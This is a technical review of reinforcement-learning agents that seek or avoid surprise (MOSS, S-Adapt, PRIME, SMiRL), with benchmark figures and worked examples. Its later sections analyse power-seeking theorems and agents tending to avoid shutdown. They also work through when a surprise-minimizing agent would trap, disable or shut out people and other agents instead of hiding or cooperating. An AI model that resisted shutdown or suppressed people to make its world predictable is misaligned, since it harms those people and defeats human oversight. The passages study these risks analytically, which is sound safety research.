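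### Do the surprise-avoiding skills help?

Before any training with task rewards, the avoiding skills were nearly useless for the benchmark tasks. With the four-legged robot, they scored 110 for standing and 43 for walking, while the seeking skills scored 767 and 306. Any benefit from the avoiding skills was therefore probably indirect, for example through changes to the experience the shared network learned from.

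Varying the share of each episode spent seeking surprise gave similar results. For the two-legged walker, the running score was 515 when the agent sought surprise 30% of the time, 531 at 50%, 599 at 60% and 535 at 100%, which is CIC. Some surprise avoidance may therefore help even in a calm environment, but the evidence comes from one robot, and its standing scores hardly changed.

The evidence that the mixture helps is better for noisy environments. When Zhao and colleagues added random errors to the walker's actions on 30% of steps, CIC's performance fell, but MOSS's was almost unaffected. In Doom, MOSS outscored a version of CIC that only avoids surprise, by 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and by about 63,500 to 51,800 in TakeCover. The Doom results include no agent that only seeks surprise, so they cannot show whether the mixture is better than both of its parts.

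When seeking and avoiding skills used the same range of numbers, the policy could not distinguish which reward applied, and performance fell sharply.

### The costs of competing and taking turns

Adversarial Surprise trains two policies that share neither parameters nor data, so Zhao and colleagues had to train the pair for 4 million steps to give each policy the usual 2 million. Hugessen and colleagues, whose agent learns from experience whether to seek or minimize surprise, say that adversarial training can also be unstable. Explore's reward depends on how good Control currently is, so the same action can stop earning reward once Control learns to respond. The experiments did not measure instability directly, and comparing only the best three of six seeds would hide some of it.

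MOSS avoids this problem because its two sets of skills do not compete. But this also means that the seeking skills get no reward for creating situations that are difficult for the avoiding skills, so nothing pushes the agent towards increasingly hard problems. In the standard schedule, the avoiding half also comes last, so the agent would gain nothing by locking a door against the seeking half.

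A fixed schedule can also change direction at the wrong time. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a household robot that mostly does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire. They tried a version that changes direction when the policy's value estimates become more uncertain for the other set of skills. With the four-legged robot, this raised the walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered the standing score from 911 to 869. It also needed extra computation and a tuned threshold.

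### Can one reward produce both behaviours?

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between rewards changes what the agent is learning even when the environment stays the same. This matters less when the policy can see which reward applies, as it can in MOSS. Their alternative, PRIME, uses a single reward that aims for

information gain about the rules − λ × randomness that would remain if the rules were known.

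With λ at 0.5, the value they use, each toss of a coin the agent knows is fair is worth −0.5 bits, so the agent should avoid the coin rather than just ignore it. In general, it should explore while there is something to learn and then prefer predictable outcomes. The program approximates information gain with a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same situation and estimates randomness from how much the next state varies.

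Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME with 15 seeds in small versions of Butterflies, which suits surprise minimization, and Maze, which does not. The Maze figures show each method's best success rate over 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| Disagreement between learned models | 1.72 | 100% |
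| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |

PRIME did well in both worlds with the same settings, but so did RND, which only seeks novelty, so these results do not show that an agent also needs a reward for avoiding surprise. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in Maze had fallen to 4%, because nothing in the maze was new anymore and the agent had no task reward for reaching the exit.

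PRIME's success in Butterflies also came mainly from novelty seeking. The program counts situations separately by how many butterflies are left, so each catch takes the agent into less familiar situations and earns it a larger bonus. Furutanpey and Dustdar have not yet compared PRIME directly with MOSS or the other switching methods.

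## Can one agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise?

MOSS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, switches between seeking and avoiding surprise on a fixed schedule, regardless of the environment. S-Adapt, the agent of Hugessen and colleagues, instead learns from experience which one suits its environment. It receives SMiRL's reward, log p(s), in some episodes and the opposite reward, −log p(s), in others. A separate learning rule picks the reward before each episode, without access to the task score.

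### How S-Adapt picks a direction

The learning rule treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying to play. Here the machines are "minimize" and "maximize", and the difficulty is deciding what counts as a payout when there is no task.

Before training starts, the program runs a random policy for some episodes and calculates the average entropy of the states it visits, H_rand. Each training episode m then goes as follows:

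1. The bandit picks a direction.
2. The agent acts and learns for the whole episode with the matching reward. The policy receives the direction as an extra input.
3. The program calculates H_m, the entropy of the model fitted to that episode's states, and gives the bandit the feedback

   f_m = |(H_m − H_rand) / H_rand|.

4. The bandit updates its average feedback for that direction.

Hugessen and colleagues reason that a random policy cannot respond to what happens, so an agent whose entropy ends up far above or below a random policy's must be exerting some control.

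To choose a direction, the bandit compares the two values of

average feedback + c·√(ln t / N),

where t is the number of episodes so far and N is how often it has picked that direction. The second term grows for a neglected direction, so the bandit keeps trying both. The constant c was √2 or 2, depending on the environment.

The entropies that Berseth and colleagues estimated for their instability test can serve as a worked example, although they come from SMiRL, a random policy and RND rather than from S-Adapt.

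| | Minimizer (nats) | Random (nats) | Maximizer (nats) | Feedback for minimizing | Feedback for maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 5.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Assault | 124.9 | 181.8 | 193.1 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Gravitar | 141.3 | 167.8 | 198.6 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Berzerk | 177.1 | 180.0 | 197.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A bandit with this feedback would learn to favour minimizing in Tetris and Assault and maximizing in Gravitar and Berzerk. The relative entropy gap leads to the same choices, because both methods compare whether the random agent is closer to the minimizer or the maximizer. S-Adapt in effect makes this comparison using its own behaviour while it learns.

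The bandit favors the better direction more strongly when the difference in feedback is larger. With constant feedback of 0.70 and 0.09 and c = √2, it would pick the worse direction in only about 55 of 50,000 episodes. With a difference as small as Gravitar's and c = 2, it would still pick the worse direction in nearly a third of 20,000 episodes. Real feedback also changes during training. Both policies start out close to random, so the bandit may seldom pick a direction that takes longer to learn but would eventually give high feedback.

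### Mazes, Tetris and butterflies

Hugessen and colleagues compared S-Adapt with a pure minimizer, a pure maximizer, a random agent and an agent trained on the task reward, using five seeds for each. In Maze, only the maximizer and S-Adapt found the exit consistently. The minimizer stood still, and even the task-trained agent was less reliable, probably because it received no reward until it reached the exit by chance.

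In Tetris, S-Adapt settled on minimizing surprise. It learned to survive the full 200 steps, as did the pure minimizer and the task-trained agent. Surprise was a better learning signal than the task reward, which was zero at every step except the one where the agent lost.

The Butterflies results were mixed. On the large map, where a random agent catches few butterflies, S-Adapt learned to minimize surprise and caught more than half. On the small map, where a random agent catches most of them, S-Adapt learned to maximize surprise by avoiding them. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies on the large map. S-Adapt avoided the butterflies at the two highest densities, kept switching between minimizing and maximizing surprise at the two middle ones, and caught nearly all the butterflies at the lowest.

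A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are ten butterflies, each free one adds 4 nats of entropy, and a caught one adds nothing.

| Caught by the random agent | H_rand (nats) | Feedback for catching all | Feedback for avoiding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The feedback measures distance from random behaviour, so the agent scores lower for doing what a random agent already does. When butterflies are easy to catch, even a random agent catches them, and the agent can make a bigger difference by leaving them alone. The feedback measures influence over entropy reasonably well, but it is a poor way to find the more useful behaviour.

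Being able to choose a direction also doesn't protect the agent from the trap in each. In the four-room example with one room of flashing lights, an agent that divides its time evenly has an observation entropy of 2.14 nats. The best maximizer reaches 3.14 nats by mostly watching the lights, which gives feedback of 0.47. A minimizer reaches zero by staying in a silent room, which gives feedback of 1. The bandit would therefore choose minimization, which leads to the dark-room problem, but maximization would have led to the noisy-television problem.

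The bandit also keeps a single average for each direction over all episodes. If a household robot needed to explore on some days and restore order on others, S-Adapt would lean towards whichever direction had the higher average. As a next step, Hugessen and colleagues suggest letting the agent adapt during an episode.

### When the score does not follow entropy

Maze, Butterflies and Tetris each suit either seeking or avoiding surprise by design. For a less favourable test, Hugessen and colleagues used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In each game, S-Adapt favoured whichever direction let it change entropy more. It scored about as well as the task-trained agent in Freeway and did similarly well in Breakout.

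In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, entropy had little relation to score. The task-trained agent and the random agent had similar entropy. The bandit's feedback for expert play would be close to zero in these games, so further training would not make it favour such play. The method worked as intended in all five games but produced good play in only two.

### The disagreement over Freeway

Hugessen and colleagues also tested the original Atari version of Freeway, which the agent plays from images. The task-trained agent scored highest, S-Adapt scored slightly higher than the maximizer, and the pure minimizer scored zero. But Fickinger and colleagues had found that SMiRL performs well in this game.

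In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. According to *JAXtari* (2026), each crossing earns a point, and a collision sends the chicken back towards the starting side. Fickinger and colleagues say SMiRL succeeds because low entropy in this game corresponds closely to staying alive and not being hit. But a chicken that never sets out also avoids the cars, and it scores nothing. On their project page, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe an agent that keeps entropy low by not moving. The agent can't affect the traffic, so keeping the chicken still is the obvious way to make the screen more predictable.

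A high score in Freeway is not good evidence of skill at dodging, either. An agent loses only some progress in a collision, so one that keeps pressing "up" should get across now and then. The maximizer moved up and down to vary what it saw, which was enough to score well.

The two experiments differed in ways that could matter. Fickinger and colleagues trained with PPO and measured surprise on images shrunk to 20 by 20 pixels, while Hugessen and colleagues used DQN and larger images. Luck also plays a large part in Freeway. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), a random policy will almost surely never score within 100,000 frames, so an agent may never discover that crossing is possible. In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), only six of ten runs without an exploration bonus found a reward, while all ten runs with a bonus for surprising events did.

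Fickinger and colleagues reported the best three of six runs, which matters a great deal when runs tend to score either well or nothing at all. If SMiRL had an even chance of learning to cross in each run, at least three of six runs would succeed 66% of the time, and the three reported runs would then all look good. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If the chance of success were the same in both experiments, the probability of at least three successes in six runs in one and none in five runs in the other would be at most about 4%. Some difference in the training set-up probably mattered too.

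The zero score is more believable as a result of surprise minimization itself, because it follows from what the reward measures and fits the behaviour that Hugessen and colleagues describe. SMiRL's high score may have been a side effect of how Fickinger and colleagues trained the agent, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

### One reward instead of a choice

PRIME, the method of Furutanpey and Dustdar, keeps a single formula throughout training. It rewards information gain and subtracts λ times the irreducible part of the expected surprise, which would remain if the agent knew the rules. Information gain is itself the expected surprise minus that irreducible part. If D is the agent's experience so far, θ the unknown rules of the environment, and S′ the next state, this gives

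target = H(S′ | s, a, D) − (1 + λ)·E_θ[H(S′ | s, a, θ)].

With λ at 0.5, an agent gains one unit for each bit of expected surprise and loses 1.5 for each bit of it that learning could never remove. Suppose an agent can toss a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed:

| What the agent knows | Expected surprise (bits) | Irreducible part (bits) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
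| The first toss was heads | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The coin is two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin is fair | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |

The target is positive while the agent is unsure and turns negative only if the coin proves fair. But PRIME's preference for predictable outcomes differs from SMiRL's, because PRIME penalizes randomness in what follows an action, while SMiRL penalizes unfamiliar states. In Tetris, the only randomness is which piece comes next, and that is equally random whether the board is tidy or nearly full. Once a PRIME agent had learned the rules, its target would give it no reason to clear rows, though Furutanpey and Dustdar did not test Tetris. Their claim that surprise minimization emerges from this reward therefore holds only where avoiding surprise means avoiding random outcomes.

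### What did the work in PRIME's experiments?

The program's substitute for information gain is a bonus based on visit counts:

bonus = 0.405·tanh²(1/√(N + 1)).

N is the number of times the agent has taken the same action from the same cell with the same number of butterflies left. The bonus is 0.235 the first time and about 0.004 after 99 repetitions. Furutanpey and Dustdar also measured disagreement among five value networks, which was meant to reflect what the agent had yet to learn. The networks' outputs soon became almost identical, with a variance of around 10⁻⁷, so nearly all of the bonus came from the counts.

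The counts leave out the butterflies' positions. Furutanpey and Dustdar justify this by pointing out that the butterflies move at random, so there is nothing to learn from where they are. But the designers, rather than the program, decided in advance that the positions were noise, and they kept the number of remaining butterflies, which changes exactly when the agent succeeds at the task.

PRIME's lead in Butterflies was wider in each run's best 20-episode stretch, when it caught 5.01 of the six butterflies per episode, against 4.32 for RND and 3.94 for SMiRL. Over whole runs, SMiRL caught 2.71, only slightly more than the 2.45 caught by an agent that walks to the centre of the map and stays there.

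RND succeeds in both worlds, which is the main difficulty for PRIME's claim, but this is unsurprising. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and found that curiosity rewards agreed closely with the designers' rewards in many games. They also found that curiosity had limitations where outcomes were random, which is where PRIME should have an advantage. But the noise in Butterflies runs out as the agent succeeds, because each caught butterfly disappears. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that neither world tests whether PRIME can avoid a lasting source of noise.

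The penalty for randomness had little effect. Late in training on Butterflies, the variance it acts on averaged about 0.0023, which limits the penalty to that amount, compared with a count bonus of 0.006. Another rule cancels the penalty when the agent is about to reach something new, and it did so in 70% of training batches on Butterflies and 94% on Maze. When Furutanpey and Dustdar switched that rule off, so that the penalty always applied, catches fell slightly to 3.34 and the best Maze success rate to 0.73. They did not report results without the penalty, which would have been the most direct test of whether the agent needs it.

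In Maze, PRIME and every other agent without a task reward declined late in training, while the task-trained agent still reached the exit every time in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected the decline and propose saving the policy at its peak, then training it on a task. But finding that peak by success rate requires knowing the task. S-Adapt has an advantage here because its model of familiar states resets each episode, so its reward for exploring doesn't run out as PRIME's does.

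The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Furutanpey and Dustdar chose PRIME's settings with both worlds in mind but kept the published settings for the other methods. PRIME used a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, and took random actions 1% of the time at the end of training instead of 5%.

Their objection to switching between rewards is weak against S-Adapt because its policy receives both the current direction and the model that sets the reward. PRIME freezes its reward for 1,000 steps at a time, but the reward still changes between periods as the counts grow, and the policy does not receive the counts as input. Furutanpey and Dustdar have not yet compared the two methods directly. A comparison would need a world with lasting noise and something worth finding, because Maze has no noise and Butterflies gradually loses it.

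## Which drive better captures power?

S-Adapt's bandit rewards a large change in entropy in either direction, on the assumption that both indicate control. "Power" also covers two different abilities. Reach is having many outcomes available, and reliability is being able to secure a chosen outcome when something interferes. A traveller with a rail pass for every line has reach, but lacks reliability if the trains may end up anywhere. Someone who can keep one cabin warm in any weather has reliability but very little reach. State-entropy maximization looks closer to reach, and surprise minimization to reliability.

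*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power in terms of the "lotteries" an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries. The set widens when the agent can reach more outcomes or has a better chance of reaching the one it chooses, so the definition includes both.

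### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put a similar idea into a single number. They draw a reward function R at random, work out how well an agent could do from state s if it acted optimally for that reward, and average over many draws:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

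For the three lamps with four buttons each, suppose every colour has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At the selector lamp, the agent picks the best of four colours, which is worth 0.8 on average. The random lamp gives a random colour and the stuck lamp always gives red, each worth 0.5 on average. The average reward per press doesn't depend on the number of presses, because the agent faces the same choice at every step. The selector lamp therefore has the highest value, just as it had the highest empowerment, even though the random lamp can match its maximum entropy and the stuck lamp can match its minimum.

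The contributions of reach and reliability can also be separated. Suppose a lamp has n colours, and each button gives its own colour with probability q and otherwise one of the others at random. The best colour is worth n/(n + 1) on average, and the remaining colours average exactly half that, so

POWER = n/(n + 1) · (1 + q)/2.

The first factor depends only on reach and the second only on reliability. With four colours and 90% reliability, POWER is 0.76. It is 0.5 with a single colour, regardless of reliability, and also with a million colours if the buttons do nothing (q = 1/n). A four-colour lamp that produces the chosen colour two thirds of the time has a POWER of 0.67, the same as a perfectly reliable two-colour lamp, but its empowerment is only 0.55 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-colour lamp.

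### Shutting the windows or locking the door

Stopping a disturbance can raise POWER, while hiding from it can lower POWER even though it reduces surprise just as effectively. Suppose an agent can walk to any of four rooms in one step, but 10% of the time a gust of wind carries it into one of the other three. It could shut the windows to stop the gusts, or it could lock itself in one room for good. The table adds a third case, in which the wind blows so hard that the agent lands in a random room at every step. It lists the entropy of the agent's next position in bits.

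| Situation | Lowest entropy the agent can reach | Highest entropy it can reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional gusts | 0.63 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Windows shut | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Locked into one room | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Drifting at random | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

As with the selector and stuck lamps, a surprise minimizer whose model has settled has no reason to prefer shutting the windows to locking itself in, although shutting the windows raises POWER and locking itself in lowers it. A state-entropy maximizer would avoid the locked room but has no reason to prefer shutting the windows to drifting.

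In this example, the gap between the two entropy columns ranks the situations in the same order as POWER and equals the agent's empowerment. An agent that can make its future either very varied or very predictable has a lot of control here. But the gap is not a reliable measure in general. If a lamp has one button that always gives red and another that gives any of the four colours at random, the gap is 2 bits, the same as for the perfect selector. Yet empowerment is about 0.56 bits and POWER is only 0.60, because the agent can't choose blue.

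Permanently stopping something can also reduce an agent's power. Suppose only the position of a wandering goat matters, and the agent can freeze the goat once, forever. Before the freeze, the agent's POWER is close to 0.8, because a patient agent can wait until the goat reaches the best of four spots. Afterwards it is 0.5, wherever the goat ended up. A surprise minimizer has a reason to freeze the goat at once, because it loses reward at every step it waits. A pen with a gate would keep the goat predictable and still let the agent move it later. The IC2 agents that froze a bouncing box therefore showed that they could control it, but they gave up further control by freezing it.

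### Different goals call for different kinds of power

POWER depends on which rewards are likely. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be switched off, the off state has the most POWER. Even when every outcome is equally likely to be the good one, which option ranks higher can depend on how demanding the agent is. Tarsney proves this with a choice that can be illustrated with two lamps and four colours. The first lamp lets the agent rule out any one colour, leaving an equal chance of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of any one colour to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

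| Agent's goal | Rule out one colour | Favour one colour |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours are good and one is bad | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One colour is good and three are bad | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Rewards independent and uniform | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The figures are the agent's expected reward. An agent that is easy to please gains most from protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please gains most from help in reaching the best. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices without further information about the agent's goals. Because the last row is a tie, POWER with uniform rewards would rate the two lamps equally, even though the difference between them matters to almost every particular agent.

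Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because of how the two measures are defined over time. Empowerment has to be calculated for a chosen horizon, and in one of their small environments its value keeps alternating between odd and even horizons. It also measures influence over only one future moment. Suppose an agent passes through one of two halls and then settles in one of two gardens. In the first building each hall leads to a different garden, while in the second both halls lead to both gardens. Empowerment is 1 bit at either step in both buildings. But if the reward for each hall and garden is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best route is worth 1.23 on average in the first building and 1.33 in the second, where the agent can choose its hall and garden separately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring influence over whole trajectories could fix empowerment.

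POWER can overstate what an agent is able to do, because it is calculated assuming the agent follows the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version based on the policies the agent actually knows. In their example, three of five end states are easy to find, and each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the environment has POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 once the agent can reach the three easy states, and would be 0.83 if it learned to reach all five. By this measure, exploration can make an agent more powerful even if its environment stays the same.

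### Two agents with the same food

In the experiment by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote on a grid with two food sources, the rival to the active-inference agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, which here rewards only the variety of its actions. The value of a situation then satisfies

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(γ · expected V after action a),

and a dead agent's value is zero. If an agent could always choose freely among five actions, V would be ln 5/(1 − γ), or about 161 nats at their discount factor of 0.99, which is what it would lose by dying.

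Each agent could store up to 30 units of energy, spent one unit per step and gained 15 from a meal. At each step, a full food source had a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. The maximum-occupancy agent roamed widely when it had more than about 15 units and headed for food when it had less. It reached both sources in 94% of episodes and spent 26% of its time on a source, compared with 41% for the active-inference agent that lived about as long. When its choices were nearly deterministic, the active-inference agent spent 99.8% of its time at a single source and visited a median of six of the 25 cells. It survived for an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 when its choices were the most random tested.

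Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the maximum-occupancy agent both explores and survives, while active inference trades one for the other. On this grid, the comparison at equal lifespans supports their claim about the maximum-occupancy agent. It is less clear how much the result depends on the penalty for death. They set it at 100, although the preference they gave the active-inference agent implied about 1,382. With the larger penalty, the active-inference agent lived much longer and used even less of the grid.

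Travel is also not the same as power. In any situation both agents have the same options, so their POWER is the same, and they differ only in which situations they bring about. An agent in one corner with fewer than eight units of energy can't reach the other corner alive. Staying near food keeps that journey possible, even if the agent never makes it. The active-inference agent may therefore have been able to reach many places it didn't visit, while the maximum-occupancy agent took some risk by travelling.

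### Keeping the display switched on

Empowerment accounts for both how many outcomes an agent can reach and how reliably it can reach them, but maximizing it can lead an agent to give up knowledge for control over something trivial. Viteri and colleagues prove this for their alarm machine, where the agent must choose between inspecting, which gives it an answer about the alarm, and playing, which gives it a working display. The display's colour is random, but an agent that plays can choose which digit appears, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment at every display step. These steps alternate with alarm steps, where it has no empowerment because its buttons don't affect the alarm. Playing therefore gives an average of half a bit per step forever, compared with zero for inspecting. An empowerment maximizer always plays, whatever its discount factor and however long its planned action sequences.

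Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by whether one agent's record could substitute for another's. An agent that inspected the alarm knows the display's odds, so it can make up digits and colours as typical as those the other agent would have recorded. The agent that played with the display cannot reproduce the answer about the alarm, because after any finite silence, an alarm that never rings looks the same as one that will ring later. Whatever rule the agent uses to guess, it must be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases.

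The maximum occupancy principle has a similar weakness. In a separate five-state environment, its best policies take the one informative action, inspecting an alarm, only a third of the time. An agent rewarded for information gain inspects the alarm every time, as long as later rewards are discounted at all.

However, the alarm example is a stronger objection to empowerment as a guide to exploration than as a measure of control. The agent cannot affect the alarm in either mode. If someone later offers a reward of 1 for displaying a chosen digit, the agent that played can always earn it, while the one that inspected can earn it only by luck. If the reward is for saying straight after startup whether the alarm will ever ring, the agent that inspected always earns it and the other earns 0.5 on average. Tarsney notes that free information never reduces the set of lotteries an agent can choose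 from. Here the information isn't free, because the agent gives up control of the display to get it, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent will later want. Standard POWER can't settle this either, since it treats the rules of the environment as known.

### The case for each drive

The best argument for state-entropy maximization is that an agent which has to visit many states needs to be able to reach them, so it has a reason to open doors and avoid traps. It also learns what its world contains, which a surprise minimizer that stays in a familiar room does not. Where outcomes follow reliably from actions, the agent's power is limited by how many states it can reach. In the formula for the lamps, going from one colour to two raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.67. The argument fails where the variety of states comes from chance rather than from the agent's actions.

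Surprise minimization has the better case in a turbulent world, where many outcomes occur anyway and few can be made to last. For example, a lamp with ten colours and 20% reliability has POWER of 0.55. Doubling the number of colours raises this only to 0.57, while raising reliability to 90% brings it to 0.86. Tetris is a turbulent world, since random play already produces almost as much variety as novelty seeking does. An agent that learns to clear rows there gains a skill that would serve many other goals. But surprise minimization rewards the agent only for the condition it settles into, not for being able to choose another.

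So neither drive is a good definition of power by itself. Maximizing state entropy is a reasonable substitute where calm is already plentiful, and minimizing surprise is a reasonable substitute where variety is. An agent that alternates between the two doesn't necessarily become powerful either, because it may get variety from a noisy room and calm from a silent one.

### Do theorems about POWER predict power-seeking?

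Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER-seeking is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a building and stay in any of its three rooms. If one of these four end states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, entering the building is best in three of the four possible cases. More generally, if the long-run outcomes of one choice contain a relabelled copy of the other's, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward will tend to avoid it.

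The result is not true by definition. In another of the paper's environments, one path leads directly to two end states and a second path keeps three within reach. The second path has more POWER (0.75 against 0.67), but it is best for only a third of reward functions, because the agent's favourite end state is usually on the direct path and the second path would take longer to reach it.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what it implies for real systems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he objects that the theorems ignore designers, who do not choose rewards at random, and that they model agents clever enough to take over the world with tools too simple to model human thought. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he adds that an agent well placed to achieve its goals may have benign ones, such as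 saving the whales. A tendency to keep options open is also much weaker than a willingness to disempower humanity in order to keep them open.

His most telling example for the two drives is Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. With 99 such states and independent uniform rewards, its POWER would be 0.99, against 0.8 for four real rooms. Treating the sheep-counting states as alike would require assumptions about what agents care about, which goes beyond counting states. State-entropy maximization has the same difficulty, since an agent trained on it might settle in Dreamland. Designers can address this, for instance by giving similar states similar rewards, but the result then depends heavily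 on their judgement of similarity.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging rewards is little guide to a particular agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it does not follow that this person nearly became a robber. Turner has become sceptical too. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about these results, he called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

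*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly answers the complaint about simple models by dropping the assumption that agents are optimal. It finds similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting. Tarsney replies with a more modest claim. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If it widens the choice in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and will accept some risk to get it. Real options rarely contain one another in this way, so Tarsney expects the argument to predict little about agents in a world of many competing powers, but much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal.

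These replies make it reasonable to expect some power-seeking from an agent with unknown goals and large opportunities. They matter less for the two drives, whose rewards are known. SMiRL's reward depends on the agent's history, so it fits the theorems only if the state includes the model of that history. Even then, most rearrangements of the reward would no longer favour familiar states, so what most of them lead an agent to do is no evidence about what SMiRL itself will do. SMiRL's behaviour depends on which of the available ways to reduce surprise is easiest, and in the house with the gusts, locking the door would work as well as shutting the windows.

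## Would a strong surprise minimizer suppress every disturbance?

Locking a door against the wind harms nobody, but suppressing a disturbance could do harm if its source is another robot, an animal or a person. Rhinehart and colleagues warn about both robots and living things, though they tested neither case. If several robots in one place each used a reward like niche creation, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because this would remove its uncertainty about them. An agent placed among living things without safeguards might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would better avoid future uncertainty.

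The warning depends on four premises:

1. The disturbance affects something that the agent's model represents.
2. The agent is able to suppress it.
3. Suppression leads to less surprise than tolerating the disturbance, hiding from it, learning to predict it or cooperating with its source.
4. Enough time remains for suppression to pay off.

### When does suppression pay?

Suppose a person's comings and goings give an agent 0.5 nats of surprise per step. Hiding in a quiet room gives it 20 nats on the way, because the route is unfamiliar, and then 0.1 nats per step. Shutting the person out permanently gives it 200 nats at first and then 0.02 nats per step. The table gives total surprise in nats.

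| Steps remaining | Tolerate | Hide | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 120 | 220 |
| 2,250 | 1,125 | 245 | 245 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,020 | 400 |

Tolerating the person is best if the episode lasts up to 50 steps, hiding is best between 50 and 2,250 steps, and suppression is best for longer episodes. As in the shelter example, heavier discounting favours options with low initial surprise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted surprise over an endless episode is 30 nats for hiding, 50 for tolerating and 202 for suppression. Suppression beats hiding only if the discount factor is above about 0.9996.

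Cooperation can change the result again. Suppose the agent and the person could agree on a timetable, with 50 nats of surprise at first and then 0.03 nats per step. This would be the best option from about 430 steps to 15,000. If the timetable left no more than 0.02 nats per step, suppression would never become better than cooperation. People also prevent disturbances, for instance by mending the roof. If shutting people out added 0.05 nats per step through leaks and power cuts, cooperation would be better than suppression at every horizon.

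Even a very patient agent would leave some disturbances alone. If suppression adds 200 nats of surprise and 10,000 steps remain, suppressing a disturbance that adds less than 0.02 nats per step would increase total surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar build a similar tolerance into PRIME. Its penalty is almost zero for randomness below a scale set by the designer, and grows only logarithmically well above that scale.

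### What did trained agents do when they had a choice?

Trained agents have both hidden from disturbances and suppressed them, sometimes in the same game. Berseth and colleagues report that in the Atari game Assault, SMiRL hid on the left of the screen but was also good at shooting ships. In Carnival, it reduced the number of moving objects. The niche creation agent in DefendTheCenter shot the monsters it could see at the start, then mostly ignored the rest, turning back and forth to keep its view on the area it had just cleared.

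These results support the second and third premises only where suppression is easy. Stopping a particle took one action, and the agents had at most a few hundred steps per episode. No experiment tested whether an agent would accept a lot of surprise in order to suppress something over thousands of steps. Berseth and colleagues describe minimizing surprise over long sequences as an unsolved difficulty, so the fourth premise has the least experimental support.

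### Can a designer leave people out of the model?

Berseth and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour depends strongly on what its state includes, and suggest that designers could use this to specify tasks. A designer might therefore leave people out of the state. If the state includes only the furniture, a person walking through the room causes no surprise.

Leaving people out removes the agent's direct reason to suppress them, but a person who moves a chair still causes surprise, so the agent could learn to block the door to keep the chairs in place. It would also have no way to register that it had trapped or hurt someone, and so no reason to avoid doing so.

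A forum post, *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence*, suggests almost the reverse. The agent would perceive the world only through people, for example by chatting with them, and so would depend on them for all its information. For a pure surprise minimizer, however, the ideal informants would always give the same answer.

### Can people be part of what is familiar?

A designer could instead give the agent a model in which people are likely to be present. If a fixed model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a particular person being in the room, the agent's surprise is 0.11 nats when the person is there and 2.30 nats when they are not.

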